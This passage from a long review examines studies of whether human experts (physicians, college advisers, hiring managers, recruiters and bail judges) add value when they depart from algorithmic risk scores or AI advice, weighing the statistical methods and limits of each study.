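| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

With 1,000 pairs, every pair matched exactly on the nine inputs. If chance alone were at work, a split of at least 42 to 2 in the physicians' favour would occur about once in 18 billion attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

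The physicians may have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not in the score. That would be private information, but a hospital that records medication could add it to an algorithm. The test shows only that the physicians' decisions contained information missing from the score's nine inputs, not that they contained information no algorithm could use. One simple explanation is that the score rounds blood pressure and laboratory results into broad bands, while physicians see the exact numbers. When the researchers matched patients on the exact numbers, the split over 1,000 pairs was still 36 to 6, although none of these pairs matched perfectly.

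A bigger worry is that admission may affect the recorded outcome, because only patients in hospital can receive urgent treatment there. Suppose Ford and Gray were equally ill, but a specialist treated Ford because he was in hospital, while Gray's bleeding stopped by itself at home. The physician would then appear to have had an insight she didn't have. The researchers argue that this problem is limited, because a separate specialist decides on treatment and the data include patients who came back. But the data exclude anyone who went to a different health system. Differences between the three hospitals could also produce a positive result. If one hospital sees sicker patients and also admits more freely, admissions will predict outcomes even if its physicians can't tell which of their own patients are sicker.

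Poor matching can produce false positives as well. If the inputs within a pair differ, the real decisions may fit better simply because the physician responded to that difference. Alur and colleagues prove that, at a 5% cut-off, the chance of a false positive is at most:

0.05 + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

Here L is the number of pairs, K is the number of artificial datasets, and ε measures how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss. With 100 pairs, an ε of 0.01 raises this limit by 63 percentage points. The limit is a worst case, but in one simulation the test wrongly indicated in every run that the expert had private information. The expert in that simulation used only the algorithm's three inputs, and the researchers forced all 500 cases into pairs.

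With small samples, the test can instead miss real expertise. In another simulation, a test with 25 informative pairs had an 80% chance of detecting an expert only if she was right in about three quarters of them. With 150 pairs, being right in 60% was enough. A negative result from a small office with few disagreements is therefore weak evidence about what its staff know.

### College advisers at Georgia State

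*Discretion in the Loop*, published in November 2025, applies the swap test to people who influence outcomes instead of predicting them. Its data come from a randomised trial at Georgia State University that assigned 520 new students to an intensive advising programme and 517 to ordinary advising. The programme combined an early-warning algorithm with frequent meetings and regular reviews of each student's degree plan. After six years, it had raised the graduation rate by 7%. The trial can't isolate the effect of the advisers' judgement, because they also had much smaller caseloads.

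Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the 520 students over four years. After each meeting, they ticked which of 20 types of intervention they had made, such as advising a student to correct his schedule or see a careers counsellor. The researchers matched students on facts recorded at enrolment, including school grades, test scores and family finances, and then swapped interventions within pairs. They tested whether each type predicted a grade average of at least 3.5 that term, or enrolment for the next term.

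They tested for links in both directions, because good advisers often help students who are in trouble. An intervention that helps may still go with poor grades, just as hospital patients are less healthy than other people. Five of the 20 types passed:

| Advice to the student | Times recorded | Linked to | Pairs for and against the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review a degree plan | 1,810 | Higher grades | 70 to 41 |
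| Follow a recommended schedule | 1,601 | Enrolling next term | 24 to 8 |
| Make an appointment | 1,035 | Lower grades | 76 to 45 |
| Deal with progression problems | 666 | Lower grades | 63 to 35 |
| Correct the schedule | 503 | Lower grades | 55 to 32 |

These splits are far less lopsided than the 42 to 2 split in the hospital data. No first-year intervention predicted whether a student would still be enrolled or have graduated after four years.

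### Why records alone can't identify expert targeting

*Discretion in the Loop* calls an intervention expertly targeted if it meets three conditions. It must improve the student's outcome. The adviser must have chosen it because of a fact unavailable to the algorithm. And that fact must make it help the student more than it otherwise would, so advice that would benefit everyone equally doesn't count.

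The researchers prove that nobody can establish all three from records of inputs, interventions and outcomes alone. They do this by constructing two different situations that produce exactly the same records. The following example adds numbers to their construction.

Suppose 800 students look identical to the algorithm. An adviser helps 600 of them, and 500 of those do well. None of the 200 students who get no help do well.

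Adviser Davis could produce these records by finding out in conversation that 400 students have a problem she can solve. She helps all 400, and they all do well. She also helps 200 of the other 400, chosen at random, and half of those 200 do well.

Adviser Evans could produce the same records without learning anything about any student. He helps 600 randomly chosen students, and his help works five times out of six, regardless of who receives it.

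Davis targets her help expertly and Evans doesn't, but no statistical method can tell them apart from these records. A researcher could tell them apart with an experiment that chose at random whom each of them helped. Davis's success rate would fall from 83% to 75%, while Evans's would stay at 83%.

Both advisers would pass the swap test because their help changes outcomes. For interventions, a positive result shows only that the help changed some outcomes, that the advisers used something outside the algorithm's inputs, or both.

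An expert can also fail the test. If an adviser finds struggling students and helps them just enough to catch up with their classmates, they will do no better or worse than the others. The researchers reasonably assume that effects rarely cancel out exactly, but in a sample of a few hundred students, effects that nearly cancel out would also hide her skill.

### Were two in three interventions expertly targeted?

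After cleaning the data, the researchers had 8,385 recorded interventions, of which 5,615 (67%) belonged to the five types that passed the test. They conclude that these interventions were plausibly targeted with expertise, but acknowledge that passing the test doesn't prove it.

Even so, the estimate is too high, because it counts every intervention of a type that passed the test. The evidence linking recommended schedules to enrolment comes from 32 informative pairs, 24 of which supported the link. This might show that some schedule advice was well targeted, but not that all 1,601 recommendations were.

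The researchers also matched students on facts from enrolment and left out the grades they earned later, which an algorithm could have used. An adviser who warns a second-year student about his progress has probably seen his first-year grades. Low grades tend to predict more low grades, so the warning would pass the test even if any algorithm with his transcript would have flagged him too. And because the enrolment facts were fixed, the matching could pair the same two students term after term. A lasting difference between them, such as motivation, would then count several times and make the p-values too small.

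Some of the significant results could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran 160 tests, covering 20 types of intervention, two directions and four outcomes. They corrected for multiple testing within each outcome but not across all four. A single correction across all 160 tests would have left none of the five types significant, though partly because 1,000 artificial datasets can't produce a p-value below about 0.001.

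The results also changed when the researchers varied the sample or the grade cut-off. Schedule corrections and progression problems were no longer significant when the sample included students with missing transfer records. Recommended schedules were no longer significant when it excluded the students of one adviser, who had kept patchy records. Degree planning was significant with a grade-average cut-off of 3.5 but not with any of the five others they tried. Only advice to make an appointment, which accounts for 12% of all interventions, stayed significant in every check they report.

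The advisers' written comments help to explain what they were responding to, and some record private information. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together, and another was at college mainly because of pressure from their father. But the comments contain little such evidence for the two most common interventions. Advisers gave a reason for degree planning in only six of the 484 comments on meetings that involved it. They gave a reason for recommending a schedule in 243 comments, and it was always that the student had asked. A student who asks about next term's classes probably already plans to come back. The advisers did tailor the schedule to the student in at least 81 cases, which may well have helped. For appointments, advisers cited low engagement in 109 of the 157 comments that included a reason. This often meant that the student had missed an appointment,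 which an algorithm could count, or had never made one.

Finally, none of these interventions is an override in the strict sense, because the early-warning system estimated which students were at risk but didn't recommend which of the 20 interventions to use. The EDU Ledger's *The Algorithm in the Advising Office* describes Georgia State's system, which sends more than 100,000 alerts a year to advisers, who then choose between a phone call, a meeting, a text and a routine email. The researchers also lacked the historical risk scores, so they couldn't check whether advisers disagreed with the algorithm about who was at risk, or which was right when they did.

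Asking advisers for predictions is a more direct way to find out what they know. *Human versus Machine* compares advisers' predictions with an algorithm's in a national programme for high-achieving students from lower-income families. The advisers were slightly better at predicting the quality of the college a student would enrol in. This is some evidence that advisers can judge students well, though they may have influenced where their students went.

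### Knowing something and using it well

If decisions don't affect outcomes and the matches are good, a positive swap test supports the claim that people know something missing from the algorithm's inputs, though they may still use that knowledge badly.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted the same hospital patients into seven groups by predicted risk. They formed the groups so that simple decision trees, with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row, could do little to separate the patients within each group. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups. But adding those decisions to the statistical prediction lowered its mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 among 724 patients held back for testing, and the improvement was not significant.

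Alur and colleagues then simulated policies that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to the physician. Under one policy, physicians decided only for the group where their judgement added most, and the other 86% of decisions were automated. This policy admitted 54% of the patients who had no adverse outcome, compared with 77% under the physicians. But it admitted only 97.4% of the patients who had one, compared with the physicians' 99.7% and the minimum of 99% that guidelines call for. These figures may also overstate the policy's performance, because the researchers compared 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients. Whether the policy would be an improvement depends on how many needless admissions a hospital would accept to avoid sending one seriously ill patient home. The swap test can't answer that, because its result doesn't depend on how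 harmful each mistake is.

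## Hiring managers who overrule a job test

An employer never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so researchers can't run the swap test on hiring decisions. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) instead asked whether managers who often overrule a job test hire better or worse workers than managers who rarely do.

The data cover 15 firms that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The company that supplied the data didn't allow the paper to name the job, but the work resembles data entry, test grading or call-centre work. Half of the workers leave within 99 days, and the first weeks are paid training, so these firms care a great deal about how long people stay.

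The test is an online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, reasoning and workplace situations. The vendor compares past applicants' answers with their later performance, especially how soon they quit, and an algorithm turns each new set of answers into a colour. Of the applicants in the study, 48% were green (the best rating), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the colour, and their firms encouraged them to use it, but they could still hire whomever they preferred. These managers were recruiters, who don't usually supervise the people they hire.

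### What the test added

The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare the change in job tenure at a location that introduced it with the change over the same period at locations that did not. Among 265,648 workers, those hired after their location introduced the test stayed just over 25% longer. An early draft reported a gain of about 15%, but that figure included only workers who had already left.

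The researchers found no sign that firms introduced the test first at locations where turnover was about to improve anyway. The date of adoption was unrelated to a location's earlier tenure, its trend in tenure or local unemployment. The gain might still be smaller at other firms, since the ones that buy a test are probably those that expect the most from it.

Managers with the test hired better than managers without it, so the colours contain useful information and at least some managers act on it. But this comparison doesn't show whether managers who disregarded the colours were right to do so.

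### Counting exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues count an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or hires a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. Each exception includes both a lenient override and a harsh one. For example, hiring a yellow applicant instead of a green one is lenient toward the first and harsh toward the second.

A raw count would be unfair to managers with few green applicants or many jobs to fill. The researchers therefore divide it by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and the same number of hires:

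exception rate = [yellows hired × greens unhired + reds hired × (greens unhired + yellows unhired)] / maximum possible

Suppose a manager has five green applicants, three yellow and two red, and four jobs to fill. If she hires two greens, one yellow and one red, three greens and two yellows go unhired. She hired the yellow over three greens, which makes three exceptions, and the red over three greens and two yellows, which makes five more. The most exceptions she could have made is 22, by hiring both reds and two yellows. Her exception rate is therefore 8/22, or 36%.

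| People hired | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 green | 0 | 0% |
| 3 green, 1 yellow | 2 | 9% |
| 2 green, 1 yellow, 1 red | 8 | 36% |
| 2 yellow, 2 red | 22 | 100% |

A manager who hired four people at random from this pool would average a 38% exception rate, so 36% is a lot of overruling. In the real data, a pool consists of everyone a manager was considering for one location in one month. The average rate was 22%, and 86% of hires came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would produce, so most managers were following the test to some extent.

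### Why worse hires point to bad exceptions

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. With all controls included, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average had hires whose tenure was about 6% shorter. The estimate is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to about 11%. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more. It raised tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at those one standard deviation above.

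To interpret this, Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model in which a manager hires the applicants who score highest on:

(1 − k) × a + k × b

Here a is the worker's value to the firm, which the manager can estimate from the test and from private information such as an interview. The term b covers everything else that influences her, including favouritism, mistaken beliefs and noise, and k is the weight she gives b.

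A manager can make many exceptions because she has good private information or because her k is high. If k is zero, only better information can lead her to make more exceptions than a colleague, and that information would lead to better hires. If she makes more exceptions and gets worse hires, k must be above zero. She may still know useful things about applicants, but something else also influences her choices.

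This reasoning works only if the managers were choosing from similar applicants. If one month's greens are unusually weak, a good manager would hire yellows and still end up with poor workers. The researchers compared managers within the same location and controlled for the size of the pool, the share hired and the mix of colours. They also averaged each manager's rate over all her pools, of which there were 18 for the average manager, so one bad month would matter little. But nobody assigned applicants to managers at random, so a manager who always recruits for an unpopular shift could still look like a poor judge of people.

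An exception is an override only if the manager chose it, and the data don't show job offers. If two greens turn a manager down and she hires two yellows instead, she appears to have overruled the test. The result held among pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which account for 84% of hires. Managers are less likely to have run out of greens in those pools, though greens can still decline offers. A recruiter who is slow to call people back would also lose her best applicants and appear to be overruling the test.

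Managers might have cared about more than tenure, and accepted people who would leave sooner because they worked faster. The data include output per hour, such as the number of calls handled, for about a quarter of workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not get higher output. The estimate was slightly negative, and its confidence interval excluded all but a tiny gain. But output figures exist only for people who completed training, and they don't cover things like accuracy or politeness. Recruiters in these firms also usually had targets for filling jobs on time. A recruiter who needs 20 people by 1 March may sensibly take a yellow applicant who can start at once.

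Managers are compared with one another because the outcomes of rejected applicants are mostly missing, but a few can be observed because some applicants whom a manager passed over one month were hired there later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence was clearer for exceptions in which managers hired reds. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

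This is the study's most direct evidence on whether individual exceptions were right, and it counts much more strongly against exceptions made for reds than for yellows. But it covers only people the firm eventually hired, and those still available months later may stay longer because they have few other options. The study found no link between the delay before hiring and worker quality, which makes this explanation less likely.

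The main result is also somewhat sensitive to how exceptions are counted. In the basic measure, hiring one yellow over 20 greens counts as 20 exceptions. The researchers also tried a points system that counts a yellow hire the same however many greens were passed over. In all four versions of this analysis, managers who overruled the test more still made hires who stayed for less time, but the link was statistically significant in only one.

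### A bad average can include good exceptions

Suppose green hires last 120 days on average, and a manager makes ten exceptions. In four of them, she learned something important in the interview, and those workers last 160 days. The other six are people she happened to like, and they last 80. Her exceptions average 112 days, so banning all ten would gain the firm 80 days of work in total, while banning only the six would gain 240.

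*Discretion in Hiring* can't identify the four. It also compares managers who make more exceptions with managers who make fewer, and no firm in the study took the choice away from managers. The study is nevertheless often cited as showing that removing managers' discretion improves the quality of hires. *Decision Traces* (2026), a paper on hiring data, cites it this way.

Hoffman and colleagues worded their conclusion more carefully over time. In the November 2015 draft, they wrote that managers used their discretion because of bias or poor judgement, "not because they are better informed", and advised firms to limit that discretion. In the published abstract, they write that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, "not only because they have superior private information". The later version fits the model better, since a k above zero is compatible with any amount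 of private information. They also warn that limits on discretion could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones, and that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs or teamwork.

### When an algorithm overrules the screeners

Finding out how rejected applicants would have done requires giving them a chance. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a field experiment that did this at a large company hiring software engineers. Human screeners there normally read each résumé and decide whom to interview. The company trained an algorithm on several years of résumés to predict who would get a job offer, then used it to score about 40,000 new applicants.

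The algorithm gave about 800 applicants at least a 10% chance of an offer. A computer randomly selected half of them for an automatic interview and sent the other half to the screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment, so the interviewers couldn't treat the algorithm's choices differently.

Screeners interviewed about 50% of the second half. In the first half, about 80% were interviewed, and nearly all the rest had withdrawn. The extra 30% are people the screeners would have rejected. Because the two halves are comparable, subtraction gives the average result for these people, even though nobody can identify them individually.

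Suppose each half has 400 people. The screeners' half gets 200 interviews and, say, 60 offers, while the automatic half gets 320 interviews and 104 offers. The 120 extra interviews lead to 44 extra offers, a success rate of 37%.

The offer counts are invented, but 37% is Cowgill's estimate. Candidates the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than those favoured by both the screeners and the algorithm. They were also more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined wrote more code. Many had unconventional backgrounds, such as a degree from a less prestigious college or no referral from an employee. The 2020 draft still has placeholders for some comparisons, so the sizes of these differences are less certain than their direction.

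These screeners hadn't seen the algorithm's choice, so their rejections weren't overrides. Another part of the experiment came closer to testing overrides. Before the automatic interviews took place, the company told screeners that the algorithm had picked these applicants and asked whether they agreed. Excluding applicants who had withdrawn, they agreed in 85% of cases. Screeners who didn't know the algorithm's choice had approved 60% of the comparable group. Most of the disagreement therefore disappeared when screeners knew its choice.

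The screeners also rated each of these applicants from 1 to 5. The ratings alone helped predict who would pass the interviews, but they added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's ranking. This is fairly direct evidence against useful private information, but the screeners had little opportunity to acquire any, because they worked from the same résumés as the algorithm and hadn't met the applicants. The ratings also covered only applicants who had scored well with the algorithm, which left less variation to predict.

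Cowgill attributes the algorithm's success partly to noise in the old screeners' decisions, which served as its training data. If the screeners had always rejected applicants from obscure colleges, the algorithm would have had no successful examples to learn from and would have copied their bias. Because they were inconsistent, they let a few through, and the algorithm could learn that these people did well. A company that then follows its algorithm every time will stop generating such examples by accident, and may need to experiment deliberately to keep learning.

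### Better advice and less attentive recruiters

The value of an override may also depend on how good the algorithm is. A recruiter who expects the advice to be right has less reason to read the résumé closely, and so is less likely to notice when the advice is wrong. Dell'Acqua tested this idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each.

He avoided the problem of missing outcomes by building the résumés from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical ability. The recruiters had to decide whom to interview for a software job based only on mathematical ability, so he could mark every decision right or wrong, including the rejections. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. Recruiters practiced on 12 résumés with feedback,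 then judged 32 that counted. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

| AI advice | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% more time on each résumé than those with the better one, and they were no less accurate even though the advice they received was worse. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI led recruiters to put in less effort, and that a firm may sometimes get better decisions by giving its staff a worse algorithm.

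The evidence for that last claim is thin. On right-or-wrong accuracy, the gap between the two groups was well within chance. The group with the weaker AI did better only on a ten-point measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, and that difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Recruiters with the better AI also took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI may have made recruiters more attentive, rather than the better one making them less so.

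The table also suggests that recruiters overrode accurate AI too often, even if they were inattentive. Those with the better AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied it. Those with the near-perfect AI overrode it in 15% of cases, although they knew it was almost never wrong, and nearly all of those overrides were mistakes.

We can roughly estimate from the same figures how often the overrides were right. In every 100 decisions, recruiters with the better AI overrode it 26 times and got 11 fewer right answers than the AI alone. That means about 7 or 8 of the overrides were right, or three in ten. Recruiters with the weaker AI overrode it 47 times and got about as many right answers as the AI alone, so about half of their overrides were right.

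Some of that drop would happen even if effort stayed the same, because a better algorithm makes fewer mistakes to find. Random overrides would be right 25% of the time against the weaker AI and 15% against the better one. Both groups did about twice as well, which suggests that their overrides contained information even when they didn't improve the decisions. The figure for the weaker AI is a little suspicious, though, since it implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its 25 mistakes per 100 résumés.

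The benefit of the weaker AI came mainly from highly experienced recruiters, who also gained less than their colleagues from the near-perfect AI. A habit of thinking for oneself is useful when the advice is often wrong, but it leads to worse decisions when the advice is nearly always right.

### Newer hiring tools

Most recent studies of AI in hiring don't measure whether recruiters were right to depart from its advice. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can use a list of candidates suggested by an AI system, add to it or skip it. The candidates recruiters found were most balanced by gender when they looked at the AI's list first and then searched for more people themselves. This suggests that human additions can improve fairness, but the study can't show whether they improved hiring,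 because Jobindex doesn't know which candidates got the jobs. Recruiters also chose when to use the list, often based on how hard the vacancy looked, so the vacancies with and without AI may differ.

Other tools change which information is private to the hiring manager. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a trial by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days.

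The AI in this trial collected information and people made the judgements, so there was no recommendation to override. But hiring managers have traditionally used interviews to learn things that a test can't capture. An AI interview produces a transcript, so a later algorithm could use much of what only the manager used to know. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that reports from AI interviews may be especially informative for junior technical jobs, where résumés contain little useful information.

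## Bail judges compared with their risk score at the same release rate

The hiring managers may have had different pools of applicants to choose from, a problem that courts largely avoid if they assign cases to judges by rotation. Angelova and colleagues studied such a court in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation before each bail decision. Their study tests overrides much more directly than the New York study, in which judges never saw a prediction. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and about 10% did better.

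Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Its main figures are the same as those in their 2023 working paper, and the detailed estimates below come from the working paper.

### The court and its overrides

The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants in the top band of its score for new arrests, and release for everyone else. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new offence before the case ended, and the researchers count either event as misconduct.

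Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release (3,784 harsh overrides) and 54% of its recommendations to detain (3,142 lenient overrides). They released 83% of defendants overall, close to the 84.5% that the algorithm recommended releasing. Their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention, which shows that the recommendation influenced them.

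Some of these overrides may not have been deliberate. Judges could set money bail, and the researchers count a defendant as released if he paid and as detained if he didn't. Of the people who got out against the algorithm's advice, 82% paid bail, and some of their judges may have expected the amount to keep them in jail. The researchers argue that judges in effect choose release by setting a low amount and detention by setting a high one. But the risk report contained nothing about a defendant's finances, so judges could easily be wrong about what he could pay.

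### Matching the release rate

Let M_j be the share of judge j's released defendants who commit misconduct. Let s(j) be the threshold at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as she does, and M_s(j) the misconduct rate among the people it would then release. Angelova and colleagues measure the effect of her discretion as the difference:

ΔM_j = M_j − M_s(j)

If ΔM_j is positive, she did worse than the algorithm.

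Suppose a judge releases 800 of her 1,000 defendants, while the algorithm recommends releasing 850. We first make the algorithm's threshold stricter, so that it also releases 800. The two now agree on 740 of the people to release. The judge releases 60 others whom the algorithm would detain, and the algorithm would release 60 others whom she detains. If C of the 740 commit misconduct, along with A of the judge's 60 and B of the algorithm's 60, then:

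ΔM_j = (C + A)/800 − (C + B)/800 = (A − B)/800

If A is 18 and B is 10, the judge's misconduct rate is one percentage point higher than the algorithm's.

The people they agree on cancel out, so the measure depends only on whether the judge's 60 were safer than the algorithm's 60. A judge like Adams in the earlier example, who only applies a stricter threshold, releases the same people as the matched algorithm and so scores zero.

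The measure is an average, so, as with the hiring managers, it can hide a judge's good overrides among bad ones. It also takes her release rate as given, so it can't show whether she should release more people. And because it compares her with the algorithm acting alone, it can't show whether she would do worse without a score. Researchers would have to test that by withholding the score from some cases at random, as a trial in Wisconsin did.

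### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

A is known, because the judge released those 60 people, but B is missing. Simple best-case and worst-case bounds are useless here, since they allow anything from 0% to 98% of the judges to be worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues instead use the pattern across judges to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate:

1. Choose a threshold on the risk score and keep only the defendants at or below it. An algorithm with this threshold would release all of them, so its misconduct rate would be the average risk in this group.
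2. For each judge, calculate the share of the group she released and the misconduct rate among those she released, adjusting for the shifts she worked.
3. Plot the 62 judges on a graph and fit a straight line through them.
4. Extend the line to a release rate of 100%. Its value there is the estimate of the group's average risk.
5. Repeat this for other thresholds, and join up the results to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate.

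Suppose three judges release 85%, 90% and 95% of the defendants in one group, and their misconduct rates are 12.5%, 13% and 13.5%. Extending the line through these points to a 100% release rate gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for an algorithm that releases the whole group.

In the real data, the estimated rate is 11.5% if the algorithm releases the safest 69% of defendants, 13.8% if it releases everyone it recommends releasing, and 14.7% if it releases everyone.

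Many studies that compare judges assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release, which means that judges rank defendants the same way and differ only in their thresholds. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, point out that statistical tests frequently reject this assumption, as does evidence from panels of judges who rule on the same case. A study of whether some judges are better than others also can't use this assumption, because it rules out differences in how well judges rank defendants.

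The extrapolation avoids the assumption because skill makes no difference at a release rate of 100%. Suppose two judges each release 90% of a group, with misconduct rates of 11% for the better judge and 15% for the worse. If both released everyone, they would have the same misconduct rate, since neither would be choosing whom to release. Differences in skill scatter the judges around the line, but they don't change the misconduct rate it should reach at 100%.

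If the most lenient judges are also the best at spotting dangerous people, their low misconduct rates will pull the extrapolated line down, so it will underestimate the group's risk and make the algorithm look too good. Angelova and colleagues report that the better judges are spread evenly across the range of release rates. That is reassuring, but they measure skill with the same extrapolation.

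### Most judges did worse than the score

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. The standard error is 0.5, so the true gap is probably between about 1.5 and 3.5 points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences or missed hearings a year.

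An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points). An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, but this figure is much less certain (standard error 14.1 points).

Together, the judges released 3,142 people against the algorithm's advice and detained 3,784 against it, a nearly even exchange. Of those released, 29% committed misconduct. By a rough calculation, the judges therefore matched the algorithm, contrary to the main result, only if the people they detained against its advice would have committed misconduct at a similar rate, around 28%.

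That is about twice the 14% rate among people whom the algorithm recommended releasing and the judges released. The detained group had longer records, averaging about 13 prior arrests instead of 7, so some extra risk is likely. But their extrapolated rate is only about 9%, with a standard error of about 7 points. The judges could have matched the algorithm only if that estimate were badly wrong.

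### Releasing everyone

Defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%. The estimated rate for all defendants is 14.7%, so releasing everyone would apparently have lowered the rate.

Releasing every defendant would have lowered the rate of misconduct but raised the number of people who committed it. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released 828, of whom about 132 (16%) committed misconduct. If they had released all 1,000, an estimated 147 would have done so. The rate falls because only 15 of the extra 172 people, about 9%, would have committed misconduct. If the estimate is right, the judges were jailing people who were safer on average than the people they released.

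This finding is much weaker than the comparison with the algorithm. The gap between 15.9% and 14.7% is little more than one standard error. A standard error of one percentage point in the estimate for all defendants also becomes about six points in the estimate for jailed defendants. Their true rate could therefore be as high as 20%, which would make them riskier than the people released.

The estimates put the average risk of misconduct among defendants recommended for detention at about 20%. Judges released just over half of these defendants, and 29% of those released committed misconduct. The rest would then have a rate of only about 9%, which is hard to believe because both the algorithm and the judge had marked them as dangerous. When Angelova and colleagues used a curved line instead of a straight one, the same calculation gives about 4%.

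Money bail may be part of the explanation, because defendants who can pay are released, and they aren't necessarily the safest. But the line may also underestimate risk among the highest-scoring defendants. Judges detain many of them, so including them means extending the line further beyond the observed data.

Evidence from New York City suggests the opposite. Kolesár and colleagues calculated bounds on misconduct if the city's judges released everyone, assuming only that cases reach judges at random and that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. The bounds suggest that the additional people released would have higher misconduct rates than those already released. New York's judges may have been better at choosing whom to detain, but the difference is also a reason for caution about a result that depends on linear extrapolation.

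### How much depends on the method

The claim that most judges did worse than the algorithm survives nearly everything the researchers tried. The claim that most did worse than a lottery does not:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of straight | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
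| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |
| Other cases only | 81% | 80% |

The lottery comparison is fragile because it depends on how many judges have misconduct rates above a single number, 14.7%, which comes from the longest extrapolation in the study. That number is the average risk of all defendants, which is a lottery's expected misconduct rate however many people it releases.

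Angelova and colleagues also tested how much their comparison with the algorithm depends on extending the line. They extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each threshold, then used best-case and worst-case bounds for the remaining defendants. Between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The range is narrow because, at the lower thresholds, at least one judge had usually released everyone in the group.

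The algorithm in this court was a simple points system. The researchers also trained a machine learning model on the same inputs, and it lowered misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points on average. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95% when they were compared with this model.

### Did any judges beat the algorithm?

The most encouraging finding for defenders of overrides is that 10% of judges did better, but the standard error is 6.1 points, so the true share could be anything from none to more than a fifth. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study for general readers, gives the 10% figure without this uncertainty.

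In the raw data, 24% of judges did better than the algorithm, but many of them were probably lucky, because the average judge heard only about 600 cases. If a judge releases 500 people whose true misconduct rate is 15%, chance alone could easily produce a recorded rate of 12% or 18%.

To correct for luck, the researchers assume that the judges' true differences from the algorithm follow a bell curve, estimate its centre and width, and combine it with each judge's record. This lowers the estimated share of judges who do better than the algorithm from 24% to 10%. But a bell curve always has a tail, so this estimate would be above zero even if no judge did better. A second method that makes weaker assumptions about the shape of the distribution gives 8%.

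The best evidence that the judges differ by more than luck is that their results persist. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, then compared the halves for the 54 judges who had at least 100 cases in each. If a judge's early record predicted that she would do one percentage point worse against the algorithm than another judge, she did 0.69 points worse in the later half (standard error 0.27). But a judge can be consistently better than her colleagues and still be worse than the algorithm, so this persistence doesn't show that any judge beat the algorithm.

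### Who counts as a high-skill judge

To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers divided the 62 judges into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. They classed a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability that she is worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so a judge who is 85% likely to be worse still counts as high-skill.

This definition is very loose. If 10% of judges are better than the algorithm, that is about six judges, so most of the 19 probably aren't. Since about 90% of all judges are worse than the algorithm, a judge with no informative data would have about a 0.9 probability of being worse. The cut-off therefore mostly separates judges who look somewhat better than average from the rest. The 19 also heard fewer cases, about 420 each compared with about 700 for the others, so luck plays a larger part in their records.

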